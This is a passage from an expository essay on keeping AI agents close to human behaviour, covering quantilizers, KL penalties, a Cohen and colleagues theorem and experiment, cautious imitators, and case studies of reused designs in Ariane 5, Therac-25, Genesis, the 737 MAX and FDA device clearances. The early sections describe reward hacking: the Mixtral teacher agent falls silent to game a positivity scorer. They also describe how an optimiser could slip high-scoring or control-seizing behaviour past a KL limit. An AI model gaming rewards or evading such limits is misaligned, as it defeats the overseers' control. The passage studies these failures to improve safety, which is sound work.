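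A trusted distribution that takes earlier steps into account gives some protection. If staff never pay by transfer straight after changing an address, the transfer has probability zero at that point, which remains zero when multiplied by any factor. Claude Code's permission rules lack this protection because they match each command independently of earlier ones.

The obvious remedy is to apply the limit to the whole course of action. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* shows how to do this for problems with a finite list of states and actions, and finds that the calculation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. But it assumes that the hidden penalty adds up step by step, and a customer's inbox is much harder to reduce to a list of states than a board game. The limit is also far more restrictive than the same limit applied to each action separately. If a total factor of 100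 is spread evenly over 100 steps, the agent can make each action only about 4.7% more likely than it would be for a person. The agent could do better by behaving normally almost all the time and saving its whole allowance for one or two decisions.

### Close to the imitation, far from the people

A quantilizer needs the probabilities of the trusted policy, the behaviour that the agent is meant to stay close to. Developers don't have these probabilities, only records of what people did, so they use the records to train a base policy that predicts what people would do next. They then reward the agent for high scores and penalise it for moving away from the base policy. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) report that all the leading language models of the time were trained this way, and ask how much safety it provides.

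The usual penalty is based on KL divergence. For an agent's policy π and a base policy β, it is

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) · ln(π(a)/β(a))

where the sum runs over the possible sequences of actions. In words, it is the average amount of evidence that an observer would gather, from watching the agent, that the agent and not the base policy was choosing. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A budget of 10 nats allows an agent to do with certainty something that the base policy does once in about 22,000 times, and 20 nats allows something that it does once in about 485 million.

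If an agent's KL divergence from the base policy is finite, the agent never does anything that the base policy never does. Other measures don't guarantee this. Total variation distance, for example, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same event. An agent allowed a distance of 1% could take a disastrous action in nearly 1% of cases even though the base policy never takes it.

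For actions that are merely rare, though, a KL limit is much looser than a quantilizer's, because it constrains an average. Under a limit of 1 nat, an agent can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million action to about 9.5%. A quantilizer with the same divergence keeps the top 37% of the distribution and can raise that probability to only about 2.7 in a million.

The larger difficulty is that the base policy is only an imitation. Training makes KL(trusted‖base) small, so the base policy seldom gives a low probability to what people do. Safety depends on KL(agent‖trusted), which concerns what the agent does that people would not. Unlike ordinary distance, KL divergence allows the agent and the trusted policy to both be close to the base policy but far from each other, as Cohen and colleagues show with an example that amounts to tossing coins.

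The trusted coin never lands heads. The base coin, a good but imperfect imitation, lands heads 1% of the time, and the trusted coin's divergence from it is only 0.01 nats. The agent's coin is identical to the base coin, so its divergence from the base coin is zero. But it sometimes lands heads, which the trusted coin never does, so its divergence from the trusted coin is infinite.

Something similar would happen at the refund desk. A learner starts by treating every rate of refunds to other accounts as equally likely, then sees 4,000 refunds, all to cards. It now gives a probability of 1 in 4,002 that the next refund will go to some other account, which is reasonable given the evidence. But an agent can make that outcome certain while diverging from the learner's prediction by only 8.3 nats, even if the staff would never do it.

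### Why an honest imitator leaves the door open

More data might seem to solve this, since the base policy would come ever closer to the people it imitates. The main theorem in Cohen and colleagues' paper says that for an ideal learner it hardly helps. The learner, known as Solomonoff induction, considers every computer program that might explain people's behaviour. It gives a program of L bits an initial weight of 2^−L, so shorter explanations count for more, and then adjusts the weights as evidence arrives. The proof runs roughly as follows:

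1. Take any program that fits the record of what people have done.
2. Write a variant that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, such as the first order placed in 2027, and from then on takes whatever actions score highest.
3. The variant is longer by some number of bits, Δ. These describe the event, the scoring rule, a search for high-scoring actions, and how close to the maximum the search should get.
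4. The two programs have made the same predictions so far, so nothing in the record favours one over the other. The variant keeps at least 2^−Δ of the original's weight.
5. When the event occurs, the learner therefore gives the high-scoring behaviour a probability of at least 2^−Δ. An agent that adopts this behaviour spends at most Δ bits of its KL budget, or about 0.69Δ nats, over its whole remaining life.

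If Δ were 20, the high-scoring behaviour would keep about a millionth of the weight, and the agent would need about 14 nats to adopt it. A real description would probably be longer, and the theorem gives no figure for any actual model. But the number of nats depends on how short the description is, not on how alarming the behaviour is or how carefully the people behaved, and "get the highest score" is short even when working out how to do so is very hard.

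Extra training data matters only because it includes simple events that would otherwise be new to the agent. Once the record includes orders from 2027, the agent has to wait for some other novelty. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm of elapsed time. They compare this to the experience of self-driving car companies, which keep encountering road conditions missing from enormous datasets.

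The theorem is alarming only if near-maximal scores are bad, as they would be if the surest way to get them were to seize control of the scoring. It shows that a suitable policy exists within the budget, but a particular training run might not find it. No real system is a Solomonoff learner, but Cohen and colleagues answer that this ideal represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure should worry anyone whose models are becoming more careful and open-minded.

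Actual neural networks can err in the opposite direction. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, trained small networks to imitate experts at simulated tasks, such as opening a door with a robotic hand. In situations the experts hadn't demonstrated, the networks became almost certain of their predictions when they should have become less certain. In new situations, a KL penalty based on such an imitator holds the agent tightly to a poor guess about what the expert would do. So a limit on KL divergence may restrain an agent too little in unfamiliar situations or tie it to the wrong behaviour, and a developer can't tell which from the size of the limit alone.

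### The silent teacher

To test part of the argument in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent from Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model that was close to the state of the art at the time. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a chat, and the original Mixtral model, which was also the base policy, wrote the student's. A separate program scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1. The chat ended after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the agent had a fixed KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole chat.

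With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student also came to say nothing, and each empty reply counted as neutral and scored 0.5. Because empty messages take up almost no space, many of these replies could fit into one chat, and the agent even switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. Most of its KL divergence from the base model came in the first few turns, because once a transcript contains several empty lines, the base model also predicts more of them. With 10 nats, the agent used nearly all its budget on the same strategy but could not always sustain it.

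Cohen and colleagues then had another model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compare pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10-nat agent against base model | Base model, 84.7% of the time | Base model, 71.0% |
| 20-nat agent against base model | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

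They doubt that a teacher repeatedly ignores remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" in even one in 22,000 real teacher-student conversations. If they are right, the 10-nat agent is further from human teachers than from the model that imitates them, as the coin example suggests. This is their judgement about the training data, which they did not measure.

In longer chats with the same total budget, the average divergence per token fell, but silence remained about as common for the 10-nat agent and became more common for the 20-nat one. A developer who monitors only the average divergence per token could conclude that an agent is staying closer to its base policy while its behaviour moves further away.

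The experiment is small and its model is old by the standards of 2026. It used one artificial task, a fairly weak model as the judge, and only a handful of training runs, one of which Cohen and colleagues discarded because the agent had learned too little. The only harm was that the teacher was rude. The experiment also does not test the most worrying step in the theory, that high-scoring behaviour is simple because it scores highest, since silence is simple for other reasons. Still, the result shows that an agent can use a modest KL budget to push a real language model into a simple pattern that people would rarely produce, and then continue it while using little more of the budget.

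### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose to fix this by changing the base policy. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a cautious imitator for settings that never restart, where one mistake can alter everything that follows. The imitator keeps every explanation of people's behaviour that is still reasonably plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these explanations assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person what to do.

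Suppose three explanations remain plausible for what staff do when a customer types in a bank account:

| Explanation | Refund to card | Refuse | Pay typed-in account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| B | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| C | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| Cautious imitator | 70% | 3% | 0% |

The last row adds up to 73%, so the cautious imitator asks for help 27% of the time. It gives the typed-in account no probability, whereas an ordinary imitator would average the three explanations and give that account a small probability, which an agent could then amplify.

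If the true explanation is among those it keeps, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people would. Any agent within a given KL budget of the imitator is therefore also within that budget of the people, a guarantee that was missing in the example of the two coins. If the people would never do something, neither will the agent. The variant programs from the proof no longer help the agent, because they can't raise the imitator's probability for an action above the one the true explanation gives.

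To make this likely, the imitator must keep explanations with very little support. The cut-off must be lower than the initial weight of the true explanation multiplied by the accepted chance of error. If a full description of the staff's behaviour took 1,000 bits, its initial weight would be 2^−1000, and the imitator would have to keep a vast number of alternatives. This makes the method intractable as defined. A developer could instead train several models and take the lowest probability any of them gives. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities. They therefore have no experimental results for the repair.

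The second drawback is that people have to be available to answer requests for help. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that these requests become rare, meaning that the cubes of the probabilities of asking add up to a finite total over infinite time. Even so, requests could stay frequent for a long time. If the total were 10, the imitator could ask 1% of the time for 10 million steps. The proof also concerns an imitator acting by itself, and an agent that pursues high scores might reach strange situations more often and need more help.

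Staying close to human behaviour also limits what the agent can achieve. Cohen and colleagues expect their method to allow performance that is decently better than human but not the best possible. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes a related agent that plans cautiously and consults a human mentor. The agent eventually performs at least about as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less, but there is only an informal argument that it would do significantly better than some mentors.

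This loss of performance is a serious obstacle to adoption. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) judges that making an agent optimise less strongly across the board would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. It sees more promise in limiting how far ahead training rewards an agent for planning. The developer rewards the agent only for short-term results and for an overseer's approval of each step. Farquhar and colleagues found that this can prevent language-model agents from learning to cheat over several steps, including in a programming task where the agent writes tests before the code.

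At the refund desk, an agent trained this way would gain nothing from changing an email address just to help a later refund succeed. The overseer would have to approve of the change when the agent made it. This removes one incentive to build harmful plans from ordinary steps, and it does not require measuring how far the agent's behaviour is from a human's. But the overseer must be able to judge what each step is likely to lead to.

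## What accident investigations found about reused designs

Someone who approves a step because it is familiar still has to foresee what it will do in its new setting. Engineers failed to do this in four projects: the Ariane 5 rocket, the Therac-25 radiation machine, the Genesis space capsule and the Boeing 737 MAX. Investigators later worked out, in unusual detail, which assumption about similarity was wrong in each project and who had a chance to notice.

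### Ariane 5: software that was right for another rocket

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a new European heavy-lift rocket, veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, a unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The project had reused this unit from Ariane 4 with almost no changes, particularly to its software.

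The program included an alignment function that works out which way is down and which way is north while the rocket is on the launch pad. On Ariane 4, the function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. This let the launch team restart a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds, without repeating an alignment that takes 45 minutes or more. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it for "commonality reasons". The Board presumed that engineers thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4 unless they had to.

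During the flight the function calculated a number related to horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, a format that cannot hold anything above 32,767. On Ariane 4's trajectory the number never came near the limit. Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the number exceeded the limit. The program had no code to handle this error, and the unit shut down. The backup unit, with identical hardware and software, had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

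The original programmers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error. They protected four and left three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80% of capacity, reasoning that those three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of the velocity variable only on Ariane 4's trajectory. The code did not record the reasoning, which was somewhere in a mass of project documents where an outside reviewer was unlikely to find it.

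The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The supplier therefore tested the unit in harsher environmental conditions than it would meet on Ariane 5, but never against the new trajectory. Full flight simulations with the real units, as originally planned, could also have revealed the fault. In 1992 the project decided to use software models of the units instead, partly because the units were already considered fully qualified and partly for reasons of simulation precision and timing. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted all these arguments as technically valid, but saw a definite risk in assuming that use on Ariane 4 had validated the unit for Ariane 5.

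The evidence for this account is strong. Investigators recovered both units, read their memories, and reproduced the failure by running the software with the actual trajectory. The same kind of simulation before launch would have exposed the fault. Ariane 4's flights could not have done so because they never produced the triggering condition.

Several of the Board's 14 recommendations concern the comparison between the two rockets. The Board told the project to include trajectory data in specifications and tests, to simulate the complete flight with as much real equipment as possible, and to run only necessary software in flight. It told engineers to identify every implicit assumption in the code about the values it received, and to check each one against the restrictions on the equipment's use. It told reviewers to consider the substance of the arguments rather than check that someone had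 carried out a verification. The programme had assumed that software was correct until shown to be faulty, and the Board preferred to assume that it was faulty until the best available methods showed otherwise. According to the journalist Furniss, the new measures could cost up to $320 million and would delay the next flight well into 1997.

### Therac-25: a fault that had only blown fuses

No official body investigated the Therac-25 accidents as a whole. The standard account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), reconstructs them from lawsuits, correspondence and FDA files. Leveson and Turner had little access to the manufacturer's internal records, so their account is more reliable on what the machine did than on why the company built it that way.

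The Therac-25 treated tumours with either an electron beam or X-rays. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had earlier worked with a French company on the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, which were older machines with a computer added for convenience. Both could run without the computer, and both kept their hardware interlocks, which are circuits and mechanical devices that prevent the beam from coming on in a dangerous configuration. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer and left out some of the interlocks because software could make the same checks. One programmer developed the software over several years from the Therac-6 program, with some routines borrowed from the Therac-20. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know about the borrowed routines until after the accidents.

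To sell the machine in the United States, AECL claimed it was substantially equivalent to an earlier product. In its 1983 safety analysis, the company assumed that testing on a simulator and "under field conditions on teletherapy units" had reduced programming errors, and it excluded any remaining errors from the analysis. This amounts to an informal proven-in-use argument. AECL put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion and gave no justification for the figure.

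Hospitals installed eleven Therac-25 machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and three of them died of complications. The best-understood accidents happened at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, which had treated more than 500 patients with its Therac-25 over two years without a serious accident. In March 1986 an operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake, and changed the entry to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and part of the program missed any change made during that time.

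This was dangerous because X-ray treatment needs a beam about 100 times as strong as electron treatment does, and a metal filter normally absorbs most of it. After the operator's correction, the machine moved the filter out of the way, as it should for electrons, but kept the beam settings for X-rays. Later simulations suggested that the patient received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second, instead of the prescribed 180. The radiation overwhelmed the sensors, so the screen showed too small a dose, and the operator pressed the key to continue.

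The operator triggered the fault because practice had made her fast at entering and correcting prescriptions. Slower typists never completed a correction within the eight seconds needed to trigger it. The hospital's physicist had to practice before he could reproduce the error, and AECL's engineer couldn't reproduce it until the physicist explained how quickly to type. So the operational profile had changed although the machine, the hospital and the kind of patient were the same.

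After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, looked for the same fault in a Therac-20 used for teaching. The machine had been blowing fuses and tripping circuit breakers ever since the centre acquired it, up to three times a week when a new class of students started and then not at all for months. Borger found that the students were triggering the same software error by editing prescriptions in unusual ways. On the Therac-20, independent circuits stopped the beam from coming on, so the error only blew fuses or tripped breakers. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the system in which software runs, not of the software itself. The Therac-20's good record depended on both its interlocks and its software, but AECL carried only the software over to the Therac-25.

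The Therac-25's own record was unreliable too. Early in 1986 AECL told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that the machine could not have burned a patient, partly because there had apparently been no similar injuries elsewhere, although the company had investigated an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, the previous summer. The FDA could not easily have corrected the claim. Leveson and Turner cite a finding by Congress's audit office that the agency learned of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

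AECL had blamed the Hamilton overdose on a faulty switch. Its engineers never reproduced the failure, but the company claimed its repair had made the Therac-25 at least 100,000 times safer. Then in January 1987 a second patient at Yakima received an overdose, caused by a different software error. A counter that could hold only 256 values returned to zero on every 256th pass, and at zero the program skipped its check that the equipment was in position. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

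The FDA concluded that software alone could not keep the Therac-25 safe. AECL's final repairs included a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse and an independent sensor for the position of the turntable that carried the filter. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended an independent position check in September 1985, before the deaths at Tyler. Leveson and Turner advise engineers not to remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control, and to make sure that no single software error can cause a catastrophe. They also suggest that rewriting software to get a simple design may often be safer than reusing it. The case supports that suggestion less, because a rewritten program would have had no record at all, while interlocks would have protected patients from the errors in either version.

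### Genesis: a comparison of drawings

Genesis was a NASA mission to bring solar wind particles back to Earth. On 8 September 2004 its capsule entered the atmosphere as planned, but no parachute opened and it hit the Utah desert at 193 miles per hour. NASA's *Genesis Mishap Investigation Board Report* attributes the crash to deceleration switches that engineers had designed into the capsule upside down. In each switch, strong deceleration should have pushed a small mass against a spring and closed a circuit, starting the parachute timer. Because the switches were upside down, the mass could not compress the spring.

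Only parts of the design came from Stardust, an earlier capsule by the same contractor, Lockheed Martin. Managers and reviewers nevertheless regarded the Genesis electronics as a "heritage" design, NASA's term for one carried over from an earlier mission. An engineer had reused Stardust's circuit diagrams, which show how the parts connect but not which way they face, and the new circuit cards held the switches the other way up. The written requirement mentioned deceleration along an axis without defining the direction. Lockheed Martin's systems engineers assumed everyone would understand it, as the Stardust team had.

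The Stardust team had also tested its switches in a centrifuge, which would have shown at once if they were the wrong way round. The Genesis team planned the same test and then dropped it. The change appeared in two management reviews only as one line on a slide, which included the words "moved to unit test; separate test not required". The unit test checked that current could flow through the switches, not which way they faced. To check this, the engineer responsible for the electronics compared the Genesis drawings with Stardust's. He was an electrical engineer without the background to read complex mechanical drawings, and he got the comparison wrong. He filed neither a request to change the verification method nor a memo describing what he had done. Either would probably have led someone to question the comparison.

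NASA's investigators listed five errors caused by confidence in heritage designs. Besides the reused requirement, the reused diagrams and the comparison of drawings, they found that design reviewers paid less attention to the parachute-firing circuits, and that an independent review team skipped the electronics because it thought a mistake in a heritage design was unlikely. That team had only three days to review the project in June 2000. By the time of the main design review, the project had budget reserves of just 7.2%. NASA, its Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Lockheed Martin all accepted this because so much of the design was supposedly proven.

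Even the Stardust design was not fully proven when Genesis crashed. It had passed its tests on the ground but had never opened a parachute on returning from space. Stardust's capsule was still in space at the time, and it landed successfully in January 2006.

The Board recommended that heritage hardware and software receive the same level of review as new designs, and that projects treat every requirement as unverified until the responsible engineer could show that the old verification was adequate. It also recommended testing every change from the earlier design. It accepted that heritage could lower cost and risk if the engineers fully understood the old design, which is harder when the original designer has moved on. It expected the extra reviews to pay for themselves through fewer lost missions, though it gave no figures. The habit it criticised was common. According to NASA's ASK Magazine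 (2013), proposals cited heritage as a reason for skipping tests "all the time".

### Boeing 737 MAX: a new function that made an aircraft seem familiar

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in all. Regulators had approved the MAX under an amended certificate, with an older 737 as the reference. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which made the nose tend to rise more in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added a software function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The approval and the short conversion course for pilots relied on the MAX's resemblance to the older aircraft, which this new function helped to produce.

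Boeing already used a version of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automatic stabiliser control function, on its KC-46 military tanker. The tanker's version compared readings from two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, while the MAX version used one sensor at a time. The first MAX version acted only in unusual manoeuvres at high speed and high g-force, and it could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds, dropped the g-force condition and raised the maximum movement to 2.5 degrees. It could also activate again after the pilots had corrected it, so two full activations could move the stabiliser most of the way to its limit.

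In 2020 the US Transportation Department's inspector general reported that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing its change to MCAS. The FAA's test pilots knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training said they did not. Those officials had agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual while they still understood it as the earlier, milder function.

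The FAA commissioned a review by experts from its own offices, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. They submitted their report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), in October 2019. Its central finding, as quoted by Reuters, was that the certification documents had "not evaluated" MCAS "as a complete and integrated function". Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the panel also found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the new design and that they knew too little about MCAS. The panel also found signs that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on employees who held delegated FAA authority. AINonline's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) adds that the FAA was too little involved to properly assess how Boeing proposed to certify the system.

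Boeing had tested in simulators how pilots would respond if MCAS moved the stabiliser by mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board pointed out in September 2019 that these tests did not include the sensor failure that would cause the mistake. In the accidents, the false sensor reading also set off several warnings at once, and the crews had to work out what was happening while dealing with them. After the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots of the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, but a second crash followed four months later.

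The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that regulators revise their rules for changed aircraft to evaluate how every change affects the whole aircraft, including its crew. It also called for criteria for deciding when an old design could no longer support the safety improvements in current rules and needed a new certificate. Before the MAX returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors, activate only once per event, and never move the stabiliser further than pilots could counteract with the control column. These changes correspond to the first three safety issues listed by the FAA (2022), which were MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and the extent of its authority over the stabiliser.

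### What Congress changed after the MAX

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act gave the FAA two years to start improving how it issues amended certificates, and adopted the panel's principle that the agency should judge changes as part of an integrated whole. It also required the FAA to consider whether some changes, such as a new flight control system or software needed to keep the aircraft stable, should rule out an amended certificate. Other sections require manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about such systems, including changes made during development, and forbid managers from interfering with employees who act for the FAA.

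Reforms to companies' internal procedures have moved fastest. A 2024 rule requires manufacturers to run a formal safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and reducing hazards, but existing certificate holders have until May 2027 to comply. Reform of the changed product rule, section 21.101, bears most directly on approval by similarity and has been slower. By mid-2025, well over two years after the deadline for starting that work, the rule was the same as before the crashes.

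Congress also made an exception to keep a familiar cockpit. The Act barred the FAA from certifying airliners after December 2022 unless their cockpit warning systems met modern standards, which the 737's do not. Days before the deadline, Congress exempted two further versions of the MAX, on condition that Boeing add other safety improvements to the whole MAX fleet. Supporters argued that pilots would be safer if every version had the same cockpit. This is a serious argument because airline pilots often switch between versions, but keeping the same cockpit also makes each old feature harder to replace as more aircraft share it.

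### Four ways the comparisons failed

The four accidents share some causes, though none of them has only one.

| Cause | Ariane 5 | Therac-25 | Genesis | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed setting | Horizontal velocity built up five times as fast | Skilled operators edited within eight seconds | Not a main cause | MCAS extended from high to low speeds |
| Removed protection | Not a main cause | Software checks replaced hardware interlocks | Not a main cause | g-force condition dropped |
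| Tests skipped because of heritage | Models replaced the real units in simulations | Safety analysis left out software errors | Drawings replaced the centrifuge test | Not a main cause |
| Small changes never judged together | Not a main cause | Software passed through three machines | Changes to layout and testing handled separately | MCAS grew in several respects during development |

A changed setting is perhaps the hardest of these causes to notice, even though it is the easiest to describe. Everyone knew both rockets' trajectories, but the partners left the new one out of the specification because nobody had connected it with a number inside the alignment function. The earlier calculation of how an agent's failure rate can rise with a new mix of work requires someone to count the right kinds of case. At Tyler, the relevant kind was corrections completed in under eight seconds, which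 nobody would have thought to record.

The errors a protection catches are evidence of what could happen if it were removed, provided someone records them. The Therac-20's blown fuses were a record of its software's errors, but hospitals treated them as a nuisance. In the refund shop, the equivalent is a list of the proposals that staff rejected or corrected before any money was paid. These proposals are a better guide than the 4,000 approved refunds to what would happen if the shop stopped reviewing, but many approval systems don't store them with the reason for each decision.

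Genesis shows how a team can skip a test while believing it has only replaced it. The centrifuge test, the electrical check and the comparison of drawings all counted as ways to verify the switches, but only the centrifuge test would have shown directly whether they worked under deceleration. A developer makes the same kind of substitution by comparing an AI agent's old and new instructions instead of running a trial of the agent. The comparison may identify every changed sentence without revealing that the new model interprets an unchanged one differently.

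MCAS is the clearest case of small changes adding up. Its limit of 2.5 degrees was only about four times the original, and extending it to lower speeds solved a real handling problem. The danger came from combining a higher limit with reliance on one sensor, repeated activation and fewer conditions for starting. Similarly, a shop might raise its AI agent's refund limit from $100 to $400, then let the agent pay into bank accounts, then let it retry a failed payment. A manager who compares each proposal only with last month's settings could reasonably approve all three. Under the aviation rule, the FAA is already supposed to consider earlier design changes together, but this did not help with MCAS because the people judging it did not have an up-to-date description of the system.

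### How often reuse goes well

Accident investigators do not report on components that worked when moved to a new product, so even a perfect set of accident reports cannot show how often equivalence claims fail. If 1,000 projects reuse a design and 1% of them fail, while 100 projects start afresh and 5% fail, investigators will write ten reports about reused designs and five about new ones, although the reused designs failed at one-fifth the rate.

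The histories of these four projects also include several successes that received much less attention. Ariane 4 flew with the same type of inertial reference system without such a failure. The 737 generation before the MAX also entered service through an amended certificate and has one of the best safety records of any airliner. AVweb's *Review Panel* notes that the international experts called for improvements to the existing certification system rather than a complete overhaul.

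A defender of tried designs could fairly cite four accidents as warnings about novelty. In December 2002 a more powerful version of Ariane 5 was lost on its first flight when the nozzle of its upgraded engine failed. The new trajectory of the original Ariane 5 was as much a cause of its 1996 explosion as the old software was, in the sense that the alignment function would have been harmless on an Ariane 4. MCAS was a new function on the 737, and the Genesis switches were upside down because someone had drawn a new circuit card. But the investigators objected that the label "proven" had covered the new parts as well as the old, so the new parts received less scrutiny than they would have in a project that everyone recognised as new.

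Investigators also have the advantage of knowing which question to ask. The Ariane Board acknowledged that reviewers had solved thousands of problems in the programme, and that this type of error was not easy to detect. Examining every reused item as thoroughly as a new one could therefore be expensive, and might take reviewers away from parts that need them more. The Genesis Board thought the expense worthwhile for spacecraft, where one inverted switch can ruin a mission. It might well not be worthwhile for a $60 refund, and a shop could get much of the benefit by fully reviewing only changes that alter where money goes or remove a check.

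## What recall records show about devices cleared by comparison

Unlike accident reports, the FDA's public records of clearances and recalls include successes. Researchers have used these records to calculate how often cleared devices are later recalled and to trace devices back through several generations of predicates.

### The metal-on-metal hip

The ASR XL was an artificial hip in which a metal ball turned inside a metal cup. Its maker, DePuy, obtained FDA clearance for it in July 2008 without a clinical study. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced its predicates back more than five decades, through 95 devices.

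The case for equivalence rested on the hip's surface, its metal-on-metal joint, and the size of its ball, which was similar to earlier ones but larger. According to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), each feature had a precedent, but no earlier device had combined all three. Ardaugh and colleagues called this a "split predicate". An email change followed by a refund can likewise be a new combination of steps that each have a precedent.

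The oldest devices in the chain of claims were three metal-on-metal hip implants sold before 1976. Manufacturers had dropped all three long before 2008 because patients who received them needed repeat surgery far more often than patients with other hip implants. The three could still support the chain because neither the FDA nor a court had ordered them off the market, but the EU rail regulation would have ruled them out as a basis for comparison.

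Australia's joint registry, which records hip operations and any revisions, or repeat surgery, had already reported high revision rates in 2007 for a related DePuy product, the ASR resurfacing implant, according to the timeline in *Framing the failure of medical implants*. It reported the same problem with the ASR XL in September 2008, two months after the US clearance. By 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of ASR XL patients needed revision within five years, more than four times the figure for all hip replacements. DePuy withdrew the device in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and worldwide in 2010.

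Ardaugh and colleagues argue that a clinical trial might have caught the problem, since the Australian registry data showed it after nine months. The data revealed the problem because they counted what happened to patients, regardless of which devices the hip resembled.

### Vaginal mesh

Surgeons implant synthetic mesh through the vagina to support organs that have slipped out of place (prolapse) or, as a sling, to hold up the bladder in women with incontinence. More than 100,000 legal cases over these implants were under way by 2017, according to Heneghan, Aronson and colleagues (2017) in *Transvaginal mesh failure*. They considered the evidence for bladder slings somewhat reassuring and the evidence for prolapse mesh controversial.

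In a companion study, Heneghan's team traced the clearance of 61 later devices back to two products, the Mersilene mesh and the ProteGen sling of 1996. They found no clinical trial evidence for any of the 61 at the time of clearance. The first randomised trials appeared a median of five years after clearance, and in one case 14 years after.

The weakest step in the chain came early, with the choice of Mersilene as ProteGen's predicate. *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair* points out that Mersilene was developed for hernia repair and that nobody had tested it in the pelvic floor. In 1999 the FDA asked makers of new mesh for data on tensile and burst strength, but not on how the material behaved under repeated loading. Researchers at the time knew little about the forces in that part of the body. Much like Ariane 5's alignment software, the material was familiar but was being used in a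 new setting.

In 2012, as reports of harm grew, the FDA ordered follow-up studies. Heneghan's team examined 119 of these orders. In 79 cases the manufacturer stopped selling the device, and in 26 it changed the stated use. Seven studies, covering 11 orders, were recruiting patients, and none had reported results. Few manufacturers were willing to pay for direct evidence once resemblance to an earlier device was no longer enough. The withdrawals don't prove that the 79 devices were dangerous, because a company may drop a safe product if a study would cost more than the sales are worth. In 2016 the FDA moved vaginal prolapse mesh into its highest risk class, which requires full premarket approval.

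Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, traced the predicates of all 77 surgical meshes, of every kind, that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. A typical mesh cited one predicate, and the predicates were on average about four and a half years old. But the meshes had a median of 33 ancestors, spread over about seven generations. Of the 74 meshes that named a predicate, 52 led back to products sold before 1976, and the other lines ended at devices with missing records.

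Twelve of the 74 devices descended from at least one of three meshes that manufacturers had recalled for flaws in design or materials, and five descended from all three. By the time of the recalls, the three meshes had been on sale for three to five years and had already served as predicates. Zargar and Carr could not tell how many descendants had inherited a flaw, since manufacturers may have changed the part that failed. The 510(k) system did not require anyone to check, and it set no deadline like the one in the EU's AI code.

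### Predicate creep and the choice of predicate

Both family trees contain predicate creep, a gradual drift away from the original device. *Left to Their Own Devices* (Hines, Lurie and colleagues, 2010) lists it among eight weaknesses in the FDA's review of new devices. Suppose each new mesh may have pores up to 10% larger than its predicate's. After seven generations, the pores could be 95% larger than the original's (1.1^7 ≈ 1.95), although no reviewer saw a difference of more than 10%.

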